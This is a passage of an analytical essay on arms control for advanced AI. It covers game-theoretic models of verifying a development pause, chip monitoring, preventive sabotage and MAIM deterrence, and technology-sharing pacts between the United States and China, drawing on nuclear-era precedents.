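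Coe and Vaynman suggest two other ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether each side complied, but the states would have to trust it, and American intelligence reportedly used United Nations inspectors in Iraq, which is a poor precedent. Better remote sensing could make some inspections unnecessary. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new monitoring technology can also improve espionage, which may make agreements harder to reach.

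### What counted as detection in time

American negotiators wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond, but they did not ask for certainty. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, explained this standard in a December 1987 speech, which the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) reproduces. He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile, but said that hidden missiles would be of little use because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being seen. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added the requirement that inspectors notice patterns of small violations.

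According to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and committed six violations, mostly sloppy paperwork and disputes about procedure, none of them militarily significant. It also failed to declare 72 missiles that it had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States learned of these in early 1990, after the deadline for destroying them, and only because East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its share. The treaty therefore met Nitze's standard even though its inspectors missed dozens of missiles. Hafemeister worked for the Senate committee that reviewed these treaties and clearly considers them a success, but he reports this failure openly.

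That standard would be harder to meet for AI. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying START* observed that only large-scale cheating would matter under the next treaty, because both sides would keep so many weapons. Two states that have paused AI development may have no such margin, and one hidden project could change who leads. The project also would not need flight tests or troops in the field. The time a state has to respond then depends on how fast its rival can catch up.

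### How long a paused leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's paper of November 2026, calculates this time for a follower that advances in two ways. Each month, its own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, and copying from the leader closes a share, *b*, of the remaining gap. If the leader stops when the gap is *g*, the follower at first gains *a* + *bg* per month, and then less as the gap shrinks and leaves less to copy.

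To find when the gap closes, add a/b to it. The sum shrinks at the constant rate b, so after t months it is (g + a/b)e^(−bt). The follower draws level when the sum has fallen to a/b, which happens after

T = (1/b) × ln(1 + bg/a) months.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's research adds 3.4 units a month and copying closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts by gaining 16.7 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept that pace. It slows down because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks, so after six months it is still 31 units behind and gaining only 7.5 a month. It catches up after 12 months, twice as long as its starting pace implied.

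A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. But it may still have too little time to respond. If the leader in the example advances at 5 units a month, its lead shrinks towards 12 units. If it then stopped, a follower that close could catch up in under three months.

These figures imply that about 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured that share; Gan infers it from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the follower is four to eight months behind and needs about a year to catch up. The implied share is 94% if the follower is four months behind and 58% if it is eight months behind.

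### The least monitoring that deters and the most states will pay for

Gan then asks whether two states would agree to pause. Survival is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the states share equally unless only one advances, in which case that state gets it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each state therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 from a breakout, where it advances and its rival does not. It gets 1.0 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses while its rival advances.

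Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. With monitoring, evidence of a breakout arrives at random, at an average of m findings a month. If it arrives within the response window, w, the other state restarts its programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the other state gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

The chance that no evidence arrives within the window is e^(−mw). A state complies if

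2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)),

which means that e^(−mw) can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, and mw must be at least 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. That is a modest requirement. A state that breaks out has only a 32% chance of being caught in time, but the 1.5 it would lose if caught is about twice the 0.7 it would gain if it got away with it.

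Each state pays 27m for monitoring that produces m findings a month. Since compliance is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. An agreement is possible at the start because 0.032 is below this limit. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even then, so the states still need some confidence in each other.

Both states pay for inspections before they choose whether to comply. This order matters because a state that could decide each time whether to inspect would stop paying for inspections of a rival that always complied, and the rival would then cheat. Game theorists call this an inspection game. With the payoffs above, suppose each inspection lowers the inspecting state's payoff by 0.04 and is certain to expose a breakout. In equilibrium, the state inspects 32% of the time and its rival cheats 10% of the time. A treaty that fixes the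 inspections in advance can prevent this cheating.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's model, a pause freezes what each state's AI can do, but both states keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, and doubling the speed of research takes four times as much compute, so a secret project's own research would run twice as fast after a year. In the simple formula, doubling *a* from 3.4 to 6.8 cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, and doubling *a* again cuts it to about 5. The full model, in which AI also speeds up research, gives similar figures.

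| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Payoff from complying, after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but complying would be worth only 0.70 after paying for the monitoring, while racing would be worth 1.0. Complying stops being worth more than racing at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. The leader is then exactly as far ahead as when the pause began, so a government that watched only the capability gap would see no warning. The AI Futures Project's own plan has the two countries pausing for five years, well past that point.

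Gan calculates how other assumptions would change the date.

| Change | Last month in which restraint is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

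The model covers only the first 31.8 months of the planned 36-month pause, because after that a breakout would take longer to succeed than the time remaining.

Joint safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan assumes it cuts the chance of catastrophe under mutual compliance from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, each state is willing to pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.4 months is enough. The agreement has to make this research conditional on compliance, because the benefit disappears if a state that breaks out can keep the research.

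States with more similar capabilities have less time to detect a violation. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. If the two states are level, a secret advance immediately puts one ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is worth little. Restraint lasts until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but it never begins if six months is enough.

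Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but an agreement could limit it. If neither state's stock of research chips grew, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months and restraint would remain supportable throughout the pause. A cap on new chips may therefore be more useful than better monitoring of existing ones, though both economies would lose the services the new chips would have provided.

### How far to trust the dates

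The payoffs are assumptions, and the result does not hold if they change moderately. By Gan's formula, no agreement could start if an unanswered breakout were worth more than about 3.9 instead of 3.2. The assumed risks are also lower than in the scenario used for the rest of the model, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of danger, the leader would rather wait than answer a breakout with a race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research had made a race survivable enough, and restraint could be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

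The game also assumes that a follower that passes the frozen leader gains a lasting advantage. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that stays frozen for the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the most advanced AI first. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important, such as disabling the leader's programme.

The minimum level of monitoring deters breakouts in this game, but 68% of any that occurred would go undetected until it was too late to respond. Compliance therefore depends on neither government wanting to take the gamble. Cutting the share detected too late to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month at a cost of 5.2, far more than the 1.5 that each state gains from cooperating. Even if both states spent that entire gain on monitoring, the share would be 51%, leaving a government that misjudged its rival's payoffs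 with little protection.

Monitoring in this model costs money but reveals no sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman assume the opposite, that inspectors cost almost nothing but may reveal a great deal. AI inspections would probably be expensive and also reveal sensitive information. In Gan's example, the agreement fails at the start if the total burden of each unit of monitoring, in money and lost security, exceeds 47. Money alone accounts for 27, so the agreement would fail if each state valued its loss of security at three-quarters of the inspection bill.

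### What inspectors could check today

Agreements on AI would mostly work by controlling chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this work into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of chips at monitored sites, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding hidden chips. They found that the eight proposals they reviewed focus mostly on the first task.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are feasible. If inspectors cannot establish what a monitored site is doing, they can have its power switched off. New chips are traceable because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not whether a government would let foreigners switch off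 its data centres.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

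If new chips are under control, states have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, which is a good reason to start recording where chips go before there is a treaty. But as researchers learn to build dangerous systems with less compute, smaller sites begin to matter and each finding costs more. If the cost of monitoring in Gan's example rose by 2% a month for this reason, restraint would be supportable for about 12 months instead of 19.

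At sites that a state has declared, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what thousands of chips have been doing:

- security features inside the chips that record their activity;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing;
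- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary espionage.

The last three are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers substantially improve them. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and few have been tested against anyone trying to defeat them. The overall finding that states "could eventually verify compliance" is a judgment about how future research will turn out.

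Some of this research addresses the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concerns a way to fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Such a fingerprint generally lets an inspector check later that a record is genuine without holding the data itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting how fast chips can exchange data, so that they can serve customers but cannot easily do large-scale training. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, these methods are meant to reveal one fact about a site and conceal the rest.

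### Whether an agreement would bind only one side

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would break an AI agreement that the United States would keep. American courts enforce treaties, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies ignored the rules. They add that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no visible change for an inspector to find. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record, and recommend that the United States deny China chips and develop AI as fast as it can.

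Dodge and Hochberg's account of verification is too broad. Most proposals ask inspectors to check how many chips a state has and whether it is training larger systems, not to police everything a model writes, which would be impossible. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible part of the supply chain. They cite smuggling and the use of foreign cloud services as proof that states would get around an agreement, but the same methods would let China get around their own policy of denying it chips.

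Germany's rearmament supports a different lesson from the one they draw. As they acknowledge, the other powers knew about the violations and chose not to act. In Gan's terms, the violations were detected but the threat to respond was not credible, so more inspectors would not have helped. The Soviet record is more disputed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* called the Soviet violations often militarily significant and cited a large radar at Krasnoyarsk as a leading example. Hafemeister agrees that the radar was a clear violation but says it could not have helped the Soviet Union shoot down American missiles.

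The sceptics' strongest argument is that China is less open than the United States. A secret American project would have to be hidden from journalists, courts and employees who could change jobs, while a Chinese one would face fewer of these risks. If the same spending produced only half as many findings in China, deterring a Chinese breakout would cost twice as much, and in Gan's example no agreement could start. China would have to accept more intrusive inspections to make up the difference. But Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to find inspections especially threatening, because they have more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

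In these models, a leader that cannot monitor its rival well enough refuses to sign, so it avoids a one-sided agreement. The sceptics' argument is therefore a good reason to reject an agreement without adequate inspection. It would rule out every agreement only if no inspections could be both thorough enough for the United States and safe enough for China. Neither side of this debate can know whether such inspections are possible until engineers have built the devices that Baker and colleagues describe and tested them against attack.

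## When one state is about to pull ahead: attack, sabotage and side payments

A state that cannot get an agreement it trusts may attack its rival's AI programme before the rival pulls ahead. It could use hackers, saboteurs or missiles, any of which might start a war. To judge whether such an attack is rational, a modeller must work out what the two states could have agreed on instead. Most work on this question builds on the bargaining model in the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

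### Why a bargain usually exists

Fearon starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, if a state would win with probability p, and war would cost it a share *a* of the stake and its rival a share *b*, both prefer peace on any terms that give the state between

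p − a and p + b.

This bargaining range is a + b wide, so costlier wars leave more room for a deal. The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that the states can divide what they are disputing. Fearon thinks the second assumption is usually safe, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. But leaders have found land harder to trade since the rise of nationalism.

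Explaining war therefore means explaining why the states failed to reach a deal that both would have preferred. One of the two explanations Fearon accepts is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' estimate without revealing how it planned to win.

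The other explanation is the commitment problem, which better information does not solve. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939, which went to war after becoming surer of what Hitler wanted. Days earlier, the foreign secretary had written that he did not "see any way of accommodating him".

### How a shift in power destroys the bargain

Suppose the leader's AI is about to strengthen its military position. The states are dividing a stake worth 1 today and a future stake worth V. The follower would win a war with probability 0.6 now but only 0.2 later. A war now would reduce the follower's payoff by 0.1 and settle both stakes for good. A war later would reduce the leader's payoff by a tenth of the future stake.

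By attacking now, the follower expects

0.6(1 + V) − 0.1.

To prevent this, the leader can offer all of today's stake and a share of the future one. But later it could get 0.8V − 0.1V = 0.7V by fighting, so it will not settle for less than that, and the follower can count on at most 0.3V. The best offer the follower can believe is therefore worth

1 + 0.3V.

Attack is the better choice once 0.3V exceeds 0.5, which happens when V is above about 1.7.

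| Future stake (V) | Attack now | Best believable offer, if the later chance is 0.2 | Best believable offer, if the later chance is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Even when V is 5, there is a deal that both states prefer to war. If a war now costs the leader nothing, the leader expects 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 if attacked, and the follower expects 3.5. Both would do better if the follower took all of today's stake and 51% of the future one, which would give it 3.55 and the leader 2.45. The leader would willingly promise this, but once it is stronger, it can get 3.5 by fighting and will demand new terms. The follower attacks because it foresees this.

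Slowing the shift can restore peace. If the follower's later chance of winning is 0.4, the leader can get only 0.5V by fighting later, so the follower can count on getting the other 0.5V. If V is 5, the follower then does as well by waiting as by attacking. The shift would have to be even smaller for this to hold when V is 10.

Powell states the condition in general form. Each state can secure some amount by force, and the bargaining surplus is what is left of the total after each receives its amount. Fighting breaks out when the amount one state can secure rises by more than the surplus from one period to the next. At a V of 5, the surplus is 0.1 and the leader's amount rises by 1.1, from 2.4 to 3.5. With the slower shift, the rise is 0.1, to 2.5, so it equals the surplus but does not exceed it.

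Powell also treats a contest with no last period. If war destroys a share d of everything in dispute and the states are very patient, the declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning jumps by more than

d / (1 − d).

If war would destroy 10% of the stake, a state gains by starting one to prevent a shift in power of more than 11 percentage points. If war would destroy 25%, the threshold rises to 33 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough to justify starting one. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. When war destroys 10%, a shift of 40 points in one period leads to war, but four shifts of 10 points over four periods do not, because the declining state can take its share of each period's benefits and still fight in the next on nearly the same terms.

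An advantage in striking first works in the same way, since a state that waits gives that advantage to its rival. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. The threat of later punishment sustained restraint in the repeated games, but it fails here because the victim would not survive to carry it out. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought striking first was a great advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks fear of a rising rival has mattered more, citing the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

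### When the shift comes from AI

Bargains between states break down when the future stake is very large and power shifts very fast, and advanced AI could create both conditions. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that the commitment problem adds more to the risk of war than private information does.

War between nuclear powers, however, would cause far greater losses than the war in the example. With V at 5, the follower attacks only if its losses from war would be less than 1.1, slightly more than everything at stake today. A full-scale nuclear war would cause many times that. The model therefore gives little reason to expect such a war over AI unless a government thinks it can keep the fighting small or believes the future stake is enormous. Forms of attack that risk smaller losses are more likely.

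The follower may also doubt that the shift is coming. If it doesn't come, the follower's later chance stays at 0.6 and it can hope for up to 0.7V. With V at 5 and losses from war as small as in the example, it attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than 50% likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists three things a rival might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. A government that is 70% sure of each, given the ones before, puts the probability of all three at 34% and waits. If it valued the future stake, V, at 20, the threshold would fall to 31% and it would attack.

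If the follower could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after the leader's breakthrough, its bargaining position would weaken much less. Some analysts fear that AI will find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 essay in which Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. The follower might also mistake a company's breakthrough for its government's. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go program as an extension of American state power, so a company's progress could lead to an attack even if its government had done nothing to provoke one.

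### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states use this fear to restrain one another. A state would hold back from an aggressive bid for dominance in AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. They argued that states are already in this position and that governments should make it more stable.

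MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power can retaliate after being attacked, whereas saboteurs have to act before the rival's project succeeds. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack. It differs from Powell's basic case because the leading state controls the shift in power and can slow it to avoid being attacked.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a formula to explain why deterrence might fail for AI. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the whole of the rival's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike. Striking first pays only if victory is worth more than

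(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D at 100 and I at 1, victory has to be worth 12 to justify a strike that works 90% of the time, and 910 to justify one that works 10% of the time. The paper argues that nothing similar protects the loser of an AI race, because the loser has no second strike. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar argument that each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. Both arguments assume that AGI makes the loser's nuclear weapons useless, an assumption Fearon disputes. They also don't refute MAIM, because they concern what happens once someone has AGI, and under MAIM sabotage is supposed to stop the project before then.

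A small calculation shows when the follower's threat to attack would make the leader slow down. Suppose the future stake is still 5, and ignore today's stake. If the leader races and isn't attacked, it gets 3.5 and the follower gets 1.5. If the leader slows down, each gets 2.5. Suppose also that an attack lowers the follower's payoff by 0.2, does 0.5 of damage to the leader, and has a probability r of forcing the leader down to the slower pace. The follower gains r − 0.2 by attacking, so it attacks if r is above 20%. A leader that expects an attack gets 3.0 − r by racing, so it slows down only if r is above 50%. If r is between 20% and 50%, the threat is credible but too weak to deter the leader. The leader races, the follower attacks, and their combined payoff is lower than if the leader had slowed down or the follower had not attacked.

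Now suppose each attack may also start a war that costs both states a further 10.

| Chance that an attack starts a war | Follower is willing to attack if r is above | Leader fears an attack enough to slow down if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 1% | 30% | 40% |
| 2% | 40% | 30% |
| 5% | 70% | 0% |
| 8% | Never willing | 0% |

Deterrence works only if r is above both figures in the same row. The leader's figure starts out higher, so a small risk of war helps by lowering it. A larger risk raises the follower's figure until the follower's threat is no longer credible and the leader can race safely.

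### Seeing the race and drawing the line

The follower also has to notice the race in time. Even if an attack would work 80% of the time with no risk of war, the leader in the example races unless it thinks the follower is at least 77% likely to notice. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), expects China to watch American AI closely and thinks American companies probably cannot keep it out. An acceleration lasting months or years would leave time to respond, but a sudden leap might not. Chinese officials could also see everything and still draw the wrong conclusion, because predicting what a new technology will do is harder than stealing its plans. Influential people in China also doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, which makes such a mistake more likely. Debs and Monteiro found that poor visibility can also provoke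 attacks.

Unlike a nuclear launch, an AI project has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable to a rival. The point usually proposed is when AI starts to speed up its own development, but that happens gradually. The leading state could add chips and lengthen training runs a little at a time, never doing enough on any one day to justify an attack. Delaney replies that vague lines can deter too. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, so it is more careful. A rival could also start with minor sabotage to show what it will not tolerate.

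These replies are only partly convincing. Both sides can see where an aircraft is, but they may disagree about what an AI system can do. With a vague line, even a leader that wants to comply gains nothing by slowing down if it is as likely to be attacked at a moderate pace as at full speed.

### Reaching the target without starting a war

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated a central objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the basic threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

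Delaney is less sure. Advanced chips sit in a limited number of large sites that depend on power lines and cables, and an attacker could corrupt a training run or merely claim to have done so, which would make the leader distrust its own system. But a leader could respond by moving its chips underground or spreading the work over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer mutual deterrence to racing because it slows both sides. But if such defences made data centres very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and they think a standoff that relied on them would be dangerously unstable.

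Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from cyberattacks through sabotage, assassinations and missile strikes to a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. Hacking is already normal between rivals, but a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside current norms. Because data centres also serve the army and the economy, Washington might see an attack on one as the start of a wider war. The attacks that carry the least risk of war are therefore also the ones the leader can most easily survive, so, in the table's terms, r and the risk of war rise together.

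Delaney's rough estimates are a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then attack in ways that delayed the United States by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and they leave out the outcome that MAIM's supporters hope for, in which the threat is so convincing that the leader slows down and nobody attacks.

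Delaney notes that a government relying on MAIM should build its data centres far from towns and military bases, so that a rival could destroy them with less loss of life, and should stop short of the strongest computer security, so that the rival could see inside. Weaker security would also let thieves copy the models, and a follower that can copy the leader's AI has less reason to attack. Such a policy might keep the peace but give up the lead, and it is hard to imagine a legislature voting for it.

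### Sabotage as the normal outcome

In MAIM, sabotage is a threat that states hope never to carry out. Root (2026) reaches a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper that models the United States and China in a series of games, each building on the last.

Root's first model is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable, even repeated play, which helps states cooperate in the standard theory. The last version adds accumulating dangers, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to others. These could create the conditions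 for cooperation to limit that spread.

A simple example, with numbers that are not Root's, shows how a growing danger can change the game. Suppose each state gets 3 if both cooperate, 4 if it alone sabotages, 2 if both do and 1 if it is the only victim. Sabotage by either state also keeps them from managing a shared danger, which lowers each state's payoff by nothing at first and by a further 0.2 each year. For the first five years, sabotage is the best choice whatever the rival does. After that, a state that expects its rival to cooperate gets less than 3 by sabotaging, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium, so the danger makes cooperation possible but not certain. The states would also have spent five years damaging each other's systems and trust. They could avoid that damage if the danger were visible from the start, which is a reason to measure it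 early.

### Reassurance and resilience

The follower has less reason to attack if it expects to keep an acceptable position after the shift. The leader can try to reassure it with promises, but the penalties that would make those promises credible may not deter a state that can defeat everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that a government that is sincere today may change its mind, or lose office, once it can dominate others. The paper therefore considers "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the leader to threaten the follower's survival. Most depend on technology that nobody has built.

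Resilience does not depend on what the rival believes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AI-enabled capabilities its adversaries develop, instead of relying on winning the race or restricting it. In the bargaining example, a follower that did the same might raise its chance of winning later from 0.2 to 0.4 and no longer have a reason to attack. The leader would have to accept a rival it could not overpower, and a hawkish government might not see that as a gain.

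### Sharing technology to keep the follower out

The leader could also offer the follower money or technology in return for not racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that offering technology has an advantage over offering money.

In their model, each state has a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader is some number of discoveries ahead. In each period a state can pay for research, which may bring a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the other state suffers a loss.

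Under the pact, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them never changes. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because the leader has already tested everything it hands over. If either breaks the pact, both return to racing.

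Whether the pact is self-enforcing depends on the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each period, and one discovery in ten is transformative. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period, which the states split equally once both have it. Research costs 1, and each state that does research imposes an expected accident loss of 0.25 on both. The winner gets 1 a period and the loser gets −4. States value a payoff next period at 95% of the same payoff now.

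| Gap, in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Races, because it has a good chance of winning | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Shares | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Stops sharing, because the follower is little threat | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises because the follower never gives up on its own. Catching up by one discovery brings it 0.45 a period, which is worth 8.55 in total. A 40% chance of that is worth 3.42, while a period of research costs it 1.25 including accidents, so it continues however far behind it is. The leader keeps the same 8.55 each time it withholds a discovery, so it shares only if it is afraid enough of losing the race.

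Higher stakes can therefore help prevent a race. If the loser loses 1 per period instead of 4, no gap prevents a race, because the leader has too little to fear. The same is true when ordinary discoveries are very valuable. When their value is low, a large gap is enough, sometimes without any sharing, because a distant follower drops out or the leader pays to avoid the follower's accidents. Real governments would struggle to tell which case they were in, since nobody can count the gap between the United States and China in discoveries.

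Sharing technology often prevents a race where cash payments fail. If the leader pays cash, the gap keeps growing until the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader then stops paying. The follower foresees this and races earlier, while it still can, so the leader has no reason to start paying. A single large payment is no better, because the follower can take it and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to punish the leader if it stops sharing. Cash payments can still work in some cases, including a few where sharing fails.

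The pact can survive imperfect monitoring. If the follower can do research in secret, it may still comply when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can agree to hand over a discovery on a fixed schedule, though bad luck may then end the pact.

The model lets the follower race but not attack, which was the option this section began with. By the figures above, the technology the follower can expect to receive before the race ends is worth about 35, and its expected loss when the leader wins is also about 35. It signs the pact because racing would probably end in the same defeat. A follower that could wreck the leader's data centres might prefer to do that. The leader also stops sharing technology when it makes its final breakthrough, which is when the follower needs help most and can no longer enforce the pact. To prevent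 an attack as well as a race, a pact would have to give the follower something that the victorious leader could not take back.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts contained no such exchange. Other countries, several of them able to build a bomb within a decade, refused to accept a treaty that permanently divided states into those with nuclear weapons and those without until they got something in return. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

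This shows that states signed partly in exchange for technology. The effect of sharing it on the spread of weapons is less clear. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made this less likely. Many states also had American or Soviet protection. A reactor is easier to tell apart from a bomb than a useful AI system is from a dangerous one, so a leader in AI would have more trouble finding something safe to share.

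### Who gives up its position first

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority under the United Nations that would control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. The United States would surrender its bombs once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls agreed later. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

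Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's proposed order of steps. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its research while the United States still had its bombs, and the United States could then have found reasons to delay. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage while the Soviet Union could continue in secret. In both cases the state that moved second would have been stronger halfway through than at the start, and neither could promise not to use that strength. Distrust and ideology may well have defeated the plan anyway, but two friendlier governments would have faced the same problem.

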